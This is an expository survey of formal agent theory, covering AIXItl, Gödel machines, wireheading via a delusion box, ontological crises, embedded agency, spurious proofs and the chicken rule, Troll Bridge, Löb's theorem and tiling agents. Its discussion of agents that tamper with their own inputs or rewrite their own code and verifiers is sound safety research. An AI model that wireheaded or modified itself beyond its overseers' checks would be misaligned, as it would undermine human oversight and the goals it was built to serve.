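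The result depends on the 1% chance. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations to predict the environment, so it would lose nothing by turning on the box. He also acknowledges that he shows his method working only in examples, not for a broad class of agents, and that the designer's description may match nothing in the learned model, or more than one thing. His note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters first, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

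The Gödel machine's design already allows this kind of utility function, because u(s, Env) takes the state of the environment as an argument. The designer would need to add axioms that define which states of Env contain a delivered parcel. AIXItl would need a larger change, because its value formula adds up rewards from many environment programs, each with its own internal states, and the designer would need a rule for recognising a parcel in all of them.

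### When the designer's model of the world is wrong

A utility function about the world also depends on the designer's ideas of what the world contains. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which the designer has defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case its utility function no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model of what exists in the agent's environment.

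AIXI avoids such crises because its value formula refers only to rewards, which remain part of its input no matter what it learns about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them.

De Blanc instead translates the utility function. If φ maps each state of the new model to states of the old one, the utility of a new state is the old utility of the states it maps to. The map may give a probability for each old state. He looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make each model predict the other's movements and observations as closely as possible.

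De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the right-end cell. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers there are five cells. His program searched for a good map ten times from random starting points. The best map it found sends each end to the same end of the old corridor, and the middle cell to the second or third old cell with a probability of about one half each. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell has 0, which is presumably what the designer wanted.

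The result is less clear for other goals. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give that cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell 0.503. Whether the middle cell should be worth about half as much depends on why the designer chose the second cell.

A proof-based agent can stop in the wrong place even if its axioms are true. Suppose the designer wants the agent to reach the right end of a corridor, thinks the corridor has four cells, and writes the goal as "position = 4". The axioms don't specify the corridor's length. If the corridor has five cells, the agent can still prove that moving to cell 4 achieves the goal, and it stops one cell short of the end.

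De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same.

### An agent outside its environment

AIXItl's value formula also assumes that the agent isn't part of the world. Hutter represents the agent and the environment as separate machines, p and q, which exchange actions and inputs but can't access each other's working memory. A robot's memory, by contrast, is a physical object that heat or a technician can change. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them.

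An invented example with two cycles shows how this can mislead a proof-based agent. In cycle 1, a robot can work beside a furnace for a reward of 1 or elsewhere for 0.5. In cycle 2, it can earn 1 by pressing a button, but not if it worked beside the furnace, because the heat would have damaged its program. Suppose the environment programs with nearly all the weight describe only the furnace and the button. V is then about 2 for the furnace and 1.5 for the other place, because V is calculated as if p keeps running correctly. The robot would actually earn 1 beside the furnace and 1.5 elsewhere. A program that proposes the furnace can claim almost 2 without violating VA(p), since V is correct as a statement about the two machines p and q.

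Defenders of AIXI reply that it can learn to avoid such damage without knowing that it is a physical machine. In some environment programs, once the agent has been near the furnace, its actions have no effect and it receives no reward. If the agent has seen other robots break down there, these programs gain weight and the value of working there falls to about 1. This is a good reply where such evidence exists, but critics answer that the agent's first evidence may be the damage itself, which comes too late to be useful.

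The critics also describe situations in which an agent has to change its own program. In one, a trading partner offers goods worth $100 for goods worth $1. The partner can't predict what a complicated program will do, so it first inspects the robot's memory and trades only if it finds a simple program that is certain to hand over the goods. A small program written for this purpose can make the trade, but AIXItl can't, however long it trains, because it can only send actions to the robot's motors and cannot write to its own memory.

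The claim that AIXItl is superior to every other program with the same limits holds at most for agents that affect the world only through their output. Some defenders blame the designer, who could have connected the agent's output to its memory. But after the first change the robot may no longer be running AIXItl, and Hutter's theorem wouldn't apply to whatever replaced it. Others point out that people can't rewrite their brains either, which is a fair comparison with people but doesn't restore the claim.

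Other agents are a further difficulty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI falls outside the class AIXI considers, because AIXI can't be computed even approximately in the way this class requires. AIXItl avoids the formal problem, since a copy of AIXItl is computable and Hutter shows its program is short. But a copy needs on the order of 2^l · t steps per cycle, and a policy program has only t, so no admitted program can predict the copy by running it.

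Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct repair, an agent called joint AIXI that uses a single distribution to predict both its own actions and its inputs. In their test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns this rule reliably, although ordinary AIXI's distribution does. No program can produce these sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. Joint AIXI can learn any deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter have more confidence in reflective AIXI, a variant whose possible environments include agents as powerful as itself, but it also requires unlimited computation.

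Ring and Orseau had already dropped the separation between agent and environment in their 2011 paper by letting the environment read and write the agent's code. Orseau and Ring later went further and treated the agent as just a set of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

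The Gödel machine has an advantage here because its program is part of its state, and Schmidhuber lets the next state depend on the environment as well as the current state. Its axioms could therefore describe a furnace that damages the program, and the machine could prove that it should stay away. But the designer has to include the possibility of such damage in the axioms. Schmidhuber's sample axiom for the instruction pointer has a condition for overflow but none for temperature, so it could be false near the furnace.

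## Stating "if I do this, that follows" as a logical conditional

AIXItl's value formula treats an action as an input to an environment program, so a different action is a different input. An agent that is part of a deterministic program has no such input to vary. It will take exactly one action, but its designer still needs a way to express what would follow from the others. Several theorists used the ordinary "if … then" of logic, which doesn't express this.

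### An agent that reads its own source code

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a world program U that calls an agent program A and returns a utility. Both programs are deterministic, and A has the source code of both. A() stands for the action that A returns, and U() for the utility that U returns. The agent works in two steps:

1. Search all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u".
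2. Find the theorem with the highest u and take its action a.

The design builds on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent considers what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a certain output everywhere the algorithm runs, including inside other agents' predictions.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers the agent a small box with $1,000 and a large box. The large box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In Slepnev's version, the program U, which computes the payoff, makes the prediction by running the agent's program, A. Let action 1 be taking only the large box and action 2 taking both. By reading U, the agent can prove that if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000, and that if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000. It takes action 1 because that payoff is higher.

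A simpler method would replace A() in the text of U with each action in turn and run the result. When a reader asked what proofs add to this, Slepnev conceded that in easy cases they add little. Proofs help when the world contains the algorithm in another form. Suppose the predictor runs a program A₂, which has different code from A but always returns the same action. Substitution changes the agent's own choice and leaves A₂ alone, so taking both boxes always seems to add $1,000. The agent therefore takes both, but the predictor has already run A₂ and left the large box empty. A proof can use the fact that A₂() = A(), so the two conditionals still give the right values.

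### Conditionals about actions that the agent doesn't take

A logical conditional with a false premise is true, which is why a program that prints nothing satisfies VA(p). If the agent takes action 1, every statement that begins "if A() = 2" is true, whether it concludes that the utility is 1,000, that the utility is 7 or, in Slepnev's example, that Santa appears. If the formal system can prove that the agent doesn't take action 2, it can also prove all of these statements. An everyday "if" statement with a false premise can be false. Someone who took the bus can truly say that walking would have taken an hour, but would be wrong to say that it would have taken a minute.

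Slepnev knew that most of the agent's theorems would have false premises, but he argued that the agent would still choose well. The agent makes the premise of its best theorem true by taking action a. If the system is sound, the agent then receives u, the utility stated in that theorem, so no proof can overstate the utility of the action the agent takes.

However, a proof can understate the utility of an action that the agent rejects. A comment under the post gives an example with probabilities instead of proofs. The world returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent consults a source that assigns 99% probability to both "if A() = 1, then U() = 1" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 5". It takes action 2, which makes both statements true.

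### The five-and-ten problem

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that valid proofs can mislead a UDT agent in the same way. The standard example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. In the version in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), U returns 5 if A() = 5 and 10 if A() = 10. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

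Let P be the statement "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA has a proof of P that is short enough for the search to find.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the $5.
3. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A() = 10 is false, which makes the second half of P true.
5. Therefore, if PA proves P, then P is true.

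By Löb's theorem, PA can prove line 5 only if it also proves P. So PA proves P, and if the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

PA's axioms are true, each step of the proof is valid, and P is a true statement about A and U. The error is in the formalisation. The designer used "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" to express what would happen if the agent took the $10, but the formula only rules out the case in which the agent takes the $10 and U returns something other than 0. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Further reasoning doesn't correct the agent, because the theorem is true, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the $10.

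### Which proof the search finds first

This agent is asymmetric, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because it takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer agent would search the shortest proofs first and act on the first pair of utilities it can prove. In this simple world, that agent takes the $10, because a very short proof shows that each bill is worth its face value.

The order of search can still favour a spurious proof. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, adds a long calculation to the part of the world program that returns 10. Suppose a proof that traces this calculation needs a million lines, while the spurious proof needs 5,000. The spurious proof is shorter because it only has to show that the agent never reaches that part of the program. A search that starts with short proofs then finds the spurious one first. If the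 long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent would make the right choice, but still because of the spurious proof.

Slepnev's main example shows that checking proofs doesn't protect an agent from whoever selects them. A separate program, Q, finds a proof and gives it to the agent, which checks it and takes the action it shows to be best. Q looks only for a proof that action 1 gives a utility of 5 and that any other action gives at most 5. Such a proof exists by the same argument from Löb's theorem. The agent finds no error in it and takes action 1, getting 5 when the alternative would have given 10.

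### Agents that don't compare actions

Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013), traces the problem to the comparison between actions. An agent that only has to prove "if I take this action, I reach the goal" makes the premise true by acting, so it reaches the goal if its proof system is sound. The same holds for a satisficer, which accepts any action with a provable utility above a fixed threshold. In a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, a satisficer with a threshold of 7 can't end up with the $5, but its designer has to know that more than 7 is available. With a threshold of 4, the agent might take either bill.

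Fallenstein also considers a "meliorizer", which takes a fallback action unless it can prove that another is better. This brings the problem back, because if the fallback is to take the $10, a spurious proof that doing so gives only 1 is enough to make the agent take the $5.

The Gödel machine resembles a meliorizer because it continues unchanged until it proves that switching is better. Schmidhuber's target theorem applies the function u to two states that differ in one bit, so it avoids the problem as long as u has a sensible value for both. A designer might instead write the comparison as two conditionals about the machine's actual behaviour, "if the machine switches, it earns m" and "if it doesn't switch, it earns n". The machine could then prove the second conditional with a very low n and switch to a poor rewrite, and both conditionals would be true.

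### Uncertainty about one's own action

A real agent can't be certain what it will do, because its hardware may fail. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this uncertainty helps much. An agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can still apply the spurious argument to that case.

The usual way to evaluate an action using probabilities is to calculate the probability of each outcome given that action, which is P(outcome and action) / P(action). This is 0/0 if the agent is certain not to take the action. A small chance that a hardware fault causes the action makes the fraction defined, but the result may still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, its circuits are probably damaged, so it expects disaster on the right-hand path even if that path is better.

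Another approach is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns from experience what each action leads to. This solves many cases, but an unpredictable action can have different consequences from a habitual one. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, so the agent could learn that stealing is beneficial. But if it stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

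### The chicken rule

A spurious proof about an action usually implies that the agent won't take that action. In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove from the definition of U that taking the $10 gives 10. If PA also proves that taking the $10 gives 0, it follows that A() ≠ 10.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which Slepnev wrote from an idea he shared with Vladimir Nesov, turns this into a remedy. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops, and therefore whether a formal system S proves a given statement. It proceeds as follows:

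1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, take action a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u for which S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such theorem, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. If S is sound, it can't prove A() ≠ a for any action a, because the agent would then take a, making the theorem false. The agent therefore never acts on the rule, but the rule still excludes the spurious proofs. S can't prove that taking the $10 gives 0, because A() ≠ 10 would follow. The agent finds the correct utilities and takes the $10. It also takes only the large box in Newcomb's problem.

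Slepnev first wrote that a proof of A() ≠ a would make S inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. The difference affects what the agent does. The system T from the earlier example, PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", is consistent but unsound. T wrongly proves that T itself proves everything. It therefore proves that the agent finds a proof of A() ≠ a for the first action it checks, and takes that action. So T also proves that the agent doesn't take the second action. When the agent checks the second action, it finds this proof and takes that action, however bad the consequences.

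In *UDT with known search order* (2014), Benson-Tilsen studied simple agents that live in a predictable universe and know the order in which they search for proofs. He found that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for these agents.

Some searches have the same effect as the rule without stating it. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it finds that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, which would contradict the proof, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome.

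Soares and Fallenstein apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Against an exact copy, the agent finds no proof that either action leads to 3. It then proves that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates.

The protection applies only when the agent reasons about itself. Suppose someone uses the same search to find the best action for a program that always returns Low, in a world where High gives 3, Medium gives 2 and Low gives 1. PA proves that this program doesn't return Medium, so it also proves "if the program returns Medium, the outcome is 3". If the search tries Medium before High, it selects Medium.

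### Cases that the chicken rule leaves open

The oracle agent gives up if some action has no provable utility. Slepnev says this often happens in games where the players have different payoffs or run different algorithms, and doesn't claim to have a good solution for those games. Randomness in the world causes a similar problem, since there may be no single outcome to prove.

The chicken rule also applies only to proofs. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. A brain scan can then show in advance that it will choose 5. This is strong evidence that it won't choose 10, but not a proof in S, so the rule doesn't apply.

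Nesov was at first enthusiastic that the rule gives every possible action a consistent set of consequences. He later found this less interesting, because replacing A with an equivalent program that S can't analyse would give much the same result. That replacement would require finding every copy of A in the world, which is the hard part of the original problem.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule leads to its own problem, which Demski (2019) presents as a story in *Troll Bridge*. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0.

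In the version with proofs, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a particularly simple agent for a similar problem. It takes the risky action if PA proves that this gives the high payoff, and otherwise takes the safe one. With Demski's payoffs, PA can reason about this agent as follows:

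1. Suppose the agent crosses. Then PA proves "if the agent crosses, U() = 10".
2. PA can confirm that the agent finds this proof, so PA also proves that the agent crosses, and that U() = 10.
3. U() is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge.

PA therefore proves "if the agent crosses, U() = −10", and the agent stays. If PA is consistent, crossing would have been safe.

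Demski accepts the agent's decision not to cross in this case, because an agent that needs proof can't rely on a bridge whose safety depends on PA's consistency. He objects to the agent's reason, because it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion when it should be unsure what would happen.

An agent that weighs probabilities should be able to do better. Suppose it gives a probability of one in a million to its logic being faulty. The expected value of crossing should then be about 9.99998. Demski's agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, stays if it gives staying a probability of 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility, or stays if they are equal. The first two clauses are a chicken rule, which the agent needs because otherwise it might have to evaluate 0/0. Any statement that its logic proves gets a probability of 1. The troll blows up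 the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first clause. The agent's logic then proves the following:

1. Suppose the logic proves "if the agent crosses, U() = −10".
2. Suppose the agent crosses. It can't have done so for the expected utility, which by line 1 is −10, against 0 for staying.
3. It must therefore have crossed because it gave crossing a probability of 0, so the troll blows up the bridge and U() = −10.
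4. So if the logic proves "if the agent crosses, U() = −10", this conditional is true.

By Löb's theorem, the logic then proves the conditional itself, so the agent values crossing at −10 and doesn't cross. Because it considers the explosion certain, it would forgo 10 to avoid a loss of any size, even 0.000001.

Random trials don't solve the problem if the troll also punishes them. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to unproved statements. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an agent based on it might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then find the argument above and never deliberately cross again. An agent that learns only from rewards, without reasoning about proofs, can keep crossing if it starts out confident enough that the bridge is safe.

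### Replies to Troll Bridge

One reader defended the proof-based agent's refusal to cross. The reader argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, and therefore that its logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can prove. Demski agrees that refusing isn't obviously irrational, but he compares the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a mad player would make it. The player can't know that the move is mad before working out what it leads to. Without that step, the player's reasoning may be circular, since the move may look mad only because the player avoids it.

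The comparison supports Demski's complaint about the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the problem is common. When the reader asked for a version in chess, Demski replied that he didn't claim such cases were common, and that Troll Bridge might simply be too hard. Another reader objected that the proof depends on what the agent does by default. Demski answered that one can adapt the troll to a different default.

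Dropping the chicken rule would remove the clause that the troll exploits, but it would let the spurious proofs back in, and Demski considers these much more common. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) proposes that the agent keep two sets of values. One set contains conditional expectations, which must follow whatever the logic proves. The agent acts on the other set, counterfactual expectations, which are separate estimates of what each action would cause.

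Suppose the counterfactual value of crossing is 10. Even if the logic proved "if the agent crosses, U() = −10", the agent could still cross because of this estimate. That is a good reason to cross, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. Line 2 of the argument then fails, and Löb's theorem no longer yields the bad conclusion. The conditional expectation can therefore also be 10, so the two values agree in practice.

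Demski argues that they should agree, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a series of bets on which it is certain to lose money. But he hasn't constructed a rule that makes them agree in general while letting them differ inside the troll argument. Experience alone may not make them agree. In a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in one box and $10 or nothing in the second, an agent may take only the second box and receive $10, yet believe forever that taking both would have given it $11.

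In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether an agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood, as much of this work assumes. Functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT by Yudkowsky and Soares, asks the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output from its actual one. Schwarz notes that they don't explain how to calculate what would follow from this. An agent could instead suppose a physical event that might have happened, such as its hand reaching for the $10. That would be enough for the five-and-ten problem, but in Newcomb's problem the agent would still need a rule implying that A₂ would have made a different prediction if the agent's hand had moved differently.

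## Whether an agent can vouch for its own axioms

The chicken rule works only if the agent's formal system is sound, and AIXItl and the Gödel machine depend similarly on their axioms. So far, the designer has had to judge whether the axioms can be trusted. But an agent that proves theorems about programs can also reason about its own proof checker, so it might seem able to judge the axioms itself.

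### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, which produced the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, is an obstacle to an agent vouching for its own axioms. The logician Martin Löb proved it in 1955. Let F be a formal system that contains enough arithmetic, and let A be any statement in its language. If F proves "if F proves A, then A", then F proves A.

The proof uses a statement L that refers to itself: "if F proves L, then A". Gödel's methods allow a logician to write such a statement in the language of arithmetic. Assume that F proves "if F proves A, then A". F can then reason as follows:

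1. Suppose F proves L.
2. F can check that proof, so F also proves "F proves L".
3. L and "F proves L" together imply A, so F proves A.
4. By the assumption, A follows.
5. Lines 1 to 4 establish "if F proves L, then A". That is L itself, so F has now proved L.
6. F can check this proof too, so it proves "F proves L", and with L it proves A.

If A is 0 = 1, the assumption amounts to "F is consistent", so the second incompleteness theorem is a special case. A designer who finds that a system containing PA proves its own consistency, stated in the ordinary way, can therefore conclude that the system is inconsistent.

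The theorem also rules out more modest guarantees. Program C, from the section on AIXItl, reports a value of 0.9, but its actual value is 0.1. Suppose the designer tries to keep the agent from wrongly trusting C by adding the axiom "if this system proves VA(C), then VA(C) is true". The enlarged system then proves VA(C), which is false, and with a large enough proof budget AIXItl follows C.

The argument uses only a few properties of "F proves", and other concepts share them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies it to standard logics of knowledge and belief. In the knowledge logics S4 and S5, whatever an agent knows is true. Once statements can refer to themselves, this gives the assumption of Löb's theorem for every statement A, so the logic proves every statement. The belief logic KD45 assumes only that an agent's beliefs are consistent, but this is that assumption for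 A = "0 = 1", which is enough to derive a contradiction. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

### May a Gödel machine replace its verifier?

Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed this difficulty for the Gödel machine by email in October 2004. Yudkowsky thought that before the machine could switch to a new proof verifier, it would have to prove "if the new verifier accepts P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, the machine can't prove this in general for a verifier that uses the machine's own axioms.

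Wei Dai replied that a new prover is meant to find the same theorems faster, so the machine would need to prove only that the two provers accept the same theorems, which is an ordinary fact about two programs. Yudkowsky (2004), in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, answered that the target theorem requires higher expected utility, which speed doesn't guarantee. He imagined a machine whose policy keeps pressing a button that delivers the equivalent of a painful electric shock. A rewrite that doubles the machine's speed gives it twice as many shocks. To prove that faster is better, the machine must assume that what it is speeding up works, and it faces the original problem again if that includes its own verifier.

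Yudkowsky suggested testing the verifier separately from the rest of the machine. A new verifier would pass if the machine could prove that the new verifier accepts only proofs the old one would accept. The machine would no longer check whether those proofs lead to true conclusions. He conceded that this would weaken Schmidhuber's claim that the machine can rewrite every part of itself, because the test would have to stay unchanged. He also warned that his argument was informal and might contain a catastrophic flaw.

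*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives a toy model simple enough for comparing such rules. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those accept, and so on. Otherwise, X is a loser. X can look up whether PA proves a given statement. Suppose X says yes to chocolate and another program, N, always says no.

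The obvious rule is for X to accept Y if PA proves that Y is a winner. If PA is sound, this rule makes X a winner, but X can't accept an exact copy of itself. To prove that X is a winner, PA would have to prove that X never accepts N, and therefore that PA never proves "N is a winner". An inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including "N is a winner", so PA would have proved its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

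X might instead take its own reliability for granted, and accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts its copy, but it also accepts N:

1. Suppose PA proves that X is a loser.
2. PA then proves "if X is a winner, then N is a winner", because the premise is false.
3. X therefore accepts N, which makes X a loser.
4. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that X is a loser, then X is a loser". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that X is a loser, and X accepts N.

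A rule like Yudkowsky's does better. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and that X would accept every successor Y would accept. X accepts its copy, because the copy accepts exactly the same programs. If PA is sound, X would itself have accepted every later successor, so they all say yes and X is a winner. The drawback is that no successor can accept a program that X would reject. Yudkowsky disliked this restriction in his own proposal because he wanted an AI that could weigh the merits of different kinds of mathematics.

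This rule works because X never evaluates whether the rule is good. A machine that must justify each rewrite by its expected utility has to evaluate its own rule. A commenter in *AI reflection problem*, a later discussion of the emails, raised this objection to Wei Dai's solution. The commenter argued that the machine would have to judge its actions on the assumption that it is consistent. It could copy its theorem prover, but not the decision rule that allowed the copying, because it can't prove that actions that are good under that assumption are also good without it.

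### Tiling agents

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They called these tiling agents because the generations form a repeating pattern.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if its system F proves that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor with the same rule and the same F. The agent knows that the successor will take only actions that F proves safe. To conclude that those actions are in fact safe, the agent needs the general statement "if F proves that an action is safe, then it is safe", which F can't prove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

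The usual reason to build a successor is that it will find actions its maker can't, so the agent can't look in advance for a separate proof that each action is safe. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares named the general problem after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent can't predict a smarter successor's every action, because it would then already be as smart, so it has to reason about the successor in abstract terms. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger program can't predict its moves, but can be confident that it will win. The proof-based agent's general statement about safe actions is the same kind of abstract knowledge.

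An agent can get around this obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later system add to the one before it the axiom that whatever the earlier system proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the missing statement about T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on, until after seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows more rewrites, but still a finite number, and each successor can prove less than the agent before it.

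Another workaround, called parametric polymorphism, uses the same system in every generation. The system, K, consists of PA, a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number, and an axiom for each statement about κ. The axiom is that if κ is above 0 and K proves the statement, then the statement is true of κ − 1. The agent's goal is to avoid disaster for the next κ steps. The successor acts only if K proves that its action avoids disaster for κ steps. The first agent concludes from the axiom that the action avoids disaster for κ − 1 steps. It adds the one step under its own control, which makes κ steps in total, and approves the successor.

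K escapes Löb's theorem because κ might be 0. If it is, the new axiom has no effect, so everything K proves is true for κ = 0, provided that PA is sound. The axiom is then also true for κ = 1, which makes K's theorems true for κ = 1, and so on. Someone outside the system can therefore conclude that the agents are safe for any number of steps, but the agents can't, because K doesn't even prove that κ is above 0. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say in their summary that their methods only partially solve the underlying puzzles.

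### When trust lets an agent postpone everything

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied an agent closer to the Gödel machine. It has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a suggester, a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. The suggester may propose another action, together with a proof in a system T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, or the fallback action otherwise.

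If T is sound, the agent never does worse than its fallback policy in expected utility. The agent would like to use the same argument about a successor with the same design, and Fallenstein and Soares worked out what it would need:

1. The successor takes either its own fallback action or an action with a proof in a system T′.
2. Whatever T′ proves about such comparisons is true, so the successor does at least as well as its fallback policy.
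3. The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the first agent's.
4. The first agent therefore loses nothing by building the successor.

If T′ is the same system as T and T proves line 2, then by Löb's theorem T also proves that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. The suggester can then justify any action.

Fallenstein and Soares also show the danger without formal logic. An agent wants someone to press a button eventually, but doesn't care when. In each time step it can press the button or leave everything, including its own code, unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, in the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that its goal will be achieved either way, so it may wait. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. They call this the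 procrastination paradox.

An agent that uses ZFC presses the button at once because it can't prove that its later self will be right. The Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox here, so a remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Replacing proofs with probabilities isn't enough, since a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the obstacle has almost the same paradox.

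Fallenstein and Soares find more promise in an infinite sequence of sound systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each system proves that the next one's theorems are true if they have the form "for all n, n passes this test", such as "for every time t, the AI doesn't destroy the world before t". An agent can then move from each system to the next indefinitely.

To use the sequence, the agent must put its comparison of utilities into this form, which it can do if later rewards count for less, so that the total has a known limit. The agent then proves that for all numbers m and n, the first m rewards from the new action, plus the most that later rewards could add, come to at least the first n rewards from the fallback. A program can check this for any given m and n if it can calculate the expected rewards. The button goal doesn't fit, because "someone presses the button eventually" is a "there exists"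 statement, and the sequence doesn't guarantee that any system trusts the next one about it.

The institute where Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares worked also supported work on self-reference in HOL, a logic that several proof assistants use. In comments that Open Philanthropy published, a reviewer noted that the project had formalised a proof system inside HOL but apparently not a working proof checker for it, which a program that updates itself would need.

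Some recent work replaces proofs with expected values. In a 2025 theorem, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport show that no self-modification looks better to an agent than staying as it is if, among other assumptions, the agent knows its future self will choose the action with the highest expected utility. The theorem therefore assumes the trust in future decisions that the proof-based agents were trying to derive. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows an error in this knowledge and shows that a self-modification can then look better by at most the size of the error. With an error of 0.02, for example, some self-modification may look better, but by no more than 0.02. For the agent to become stable, the error has to shrink to zero uniformly as the agent learns, because its later observations depend on how it modifies itself.

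### Weaver's assertible statements

Shortly after the tiling paper, Weaver studied the problem using a machine M that may perform an action once it has proved a statement A in its system S. M builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M can't act on the report, because it can't infer A from "S proves A". It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though the result isn't in doubt. If the proof is extremely long, M may never finish.

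A simple solution to this case is for the designer to also let M act when it has proved "S proves A". But M might instead prove "either A is true or S proves A". This seems just as good a reason to act, yet neither rule covers it.

For each number n, let A(n) be "n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that it proves A(n) for every n. If n is not the number of such a proof, a finite check confirms it, and if n is, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). But if S is consistent, it can't prove the single statement "for all n, A(n)", because that would be a proof of its own consistency. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some system could always go from proving that it proves every instance of a statement to proving the general statement. Weaver's example shows that no consistent system of the usual kind can.

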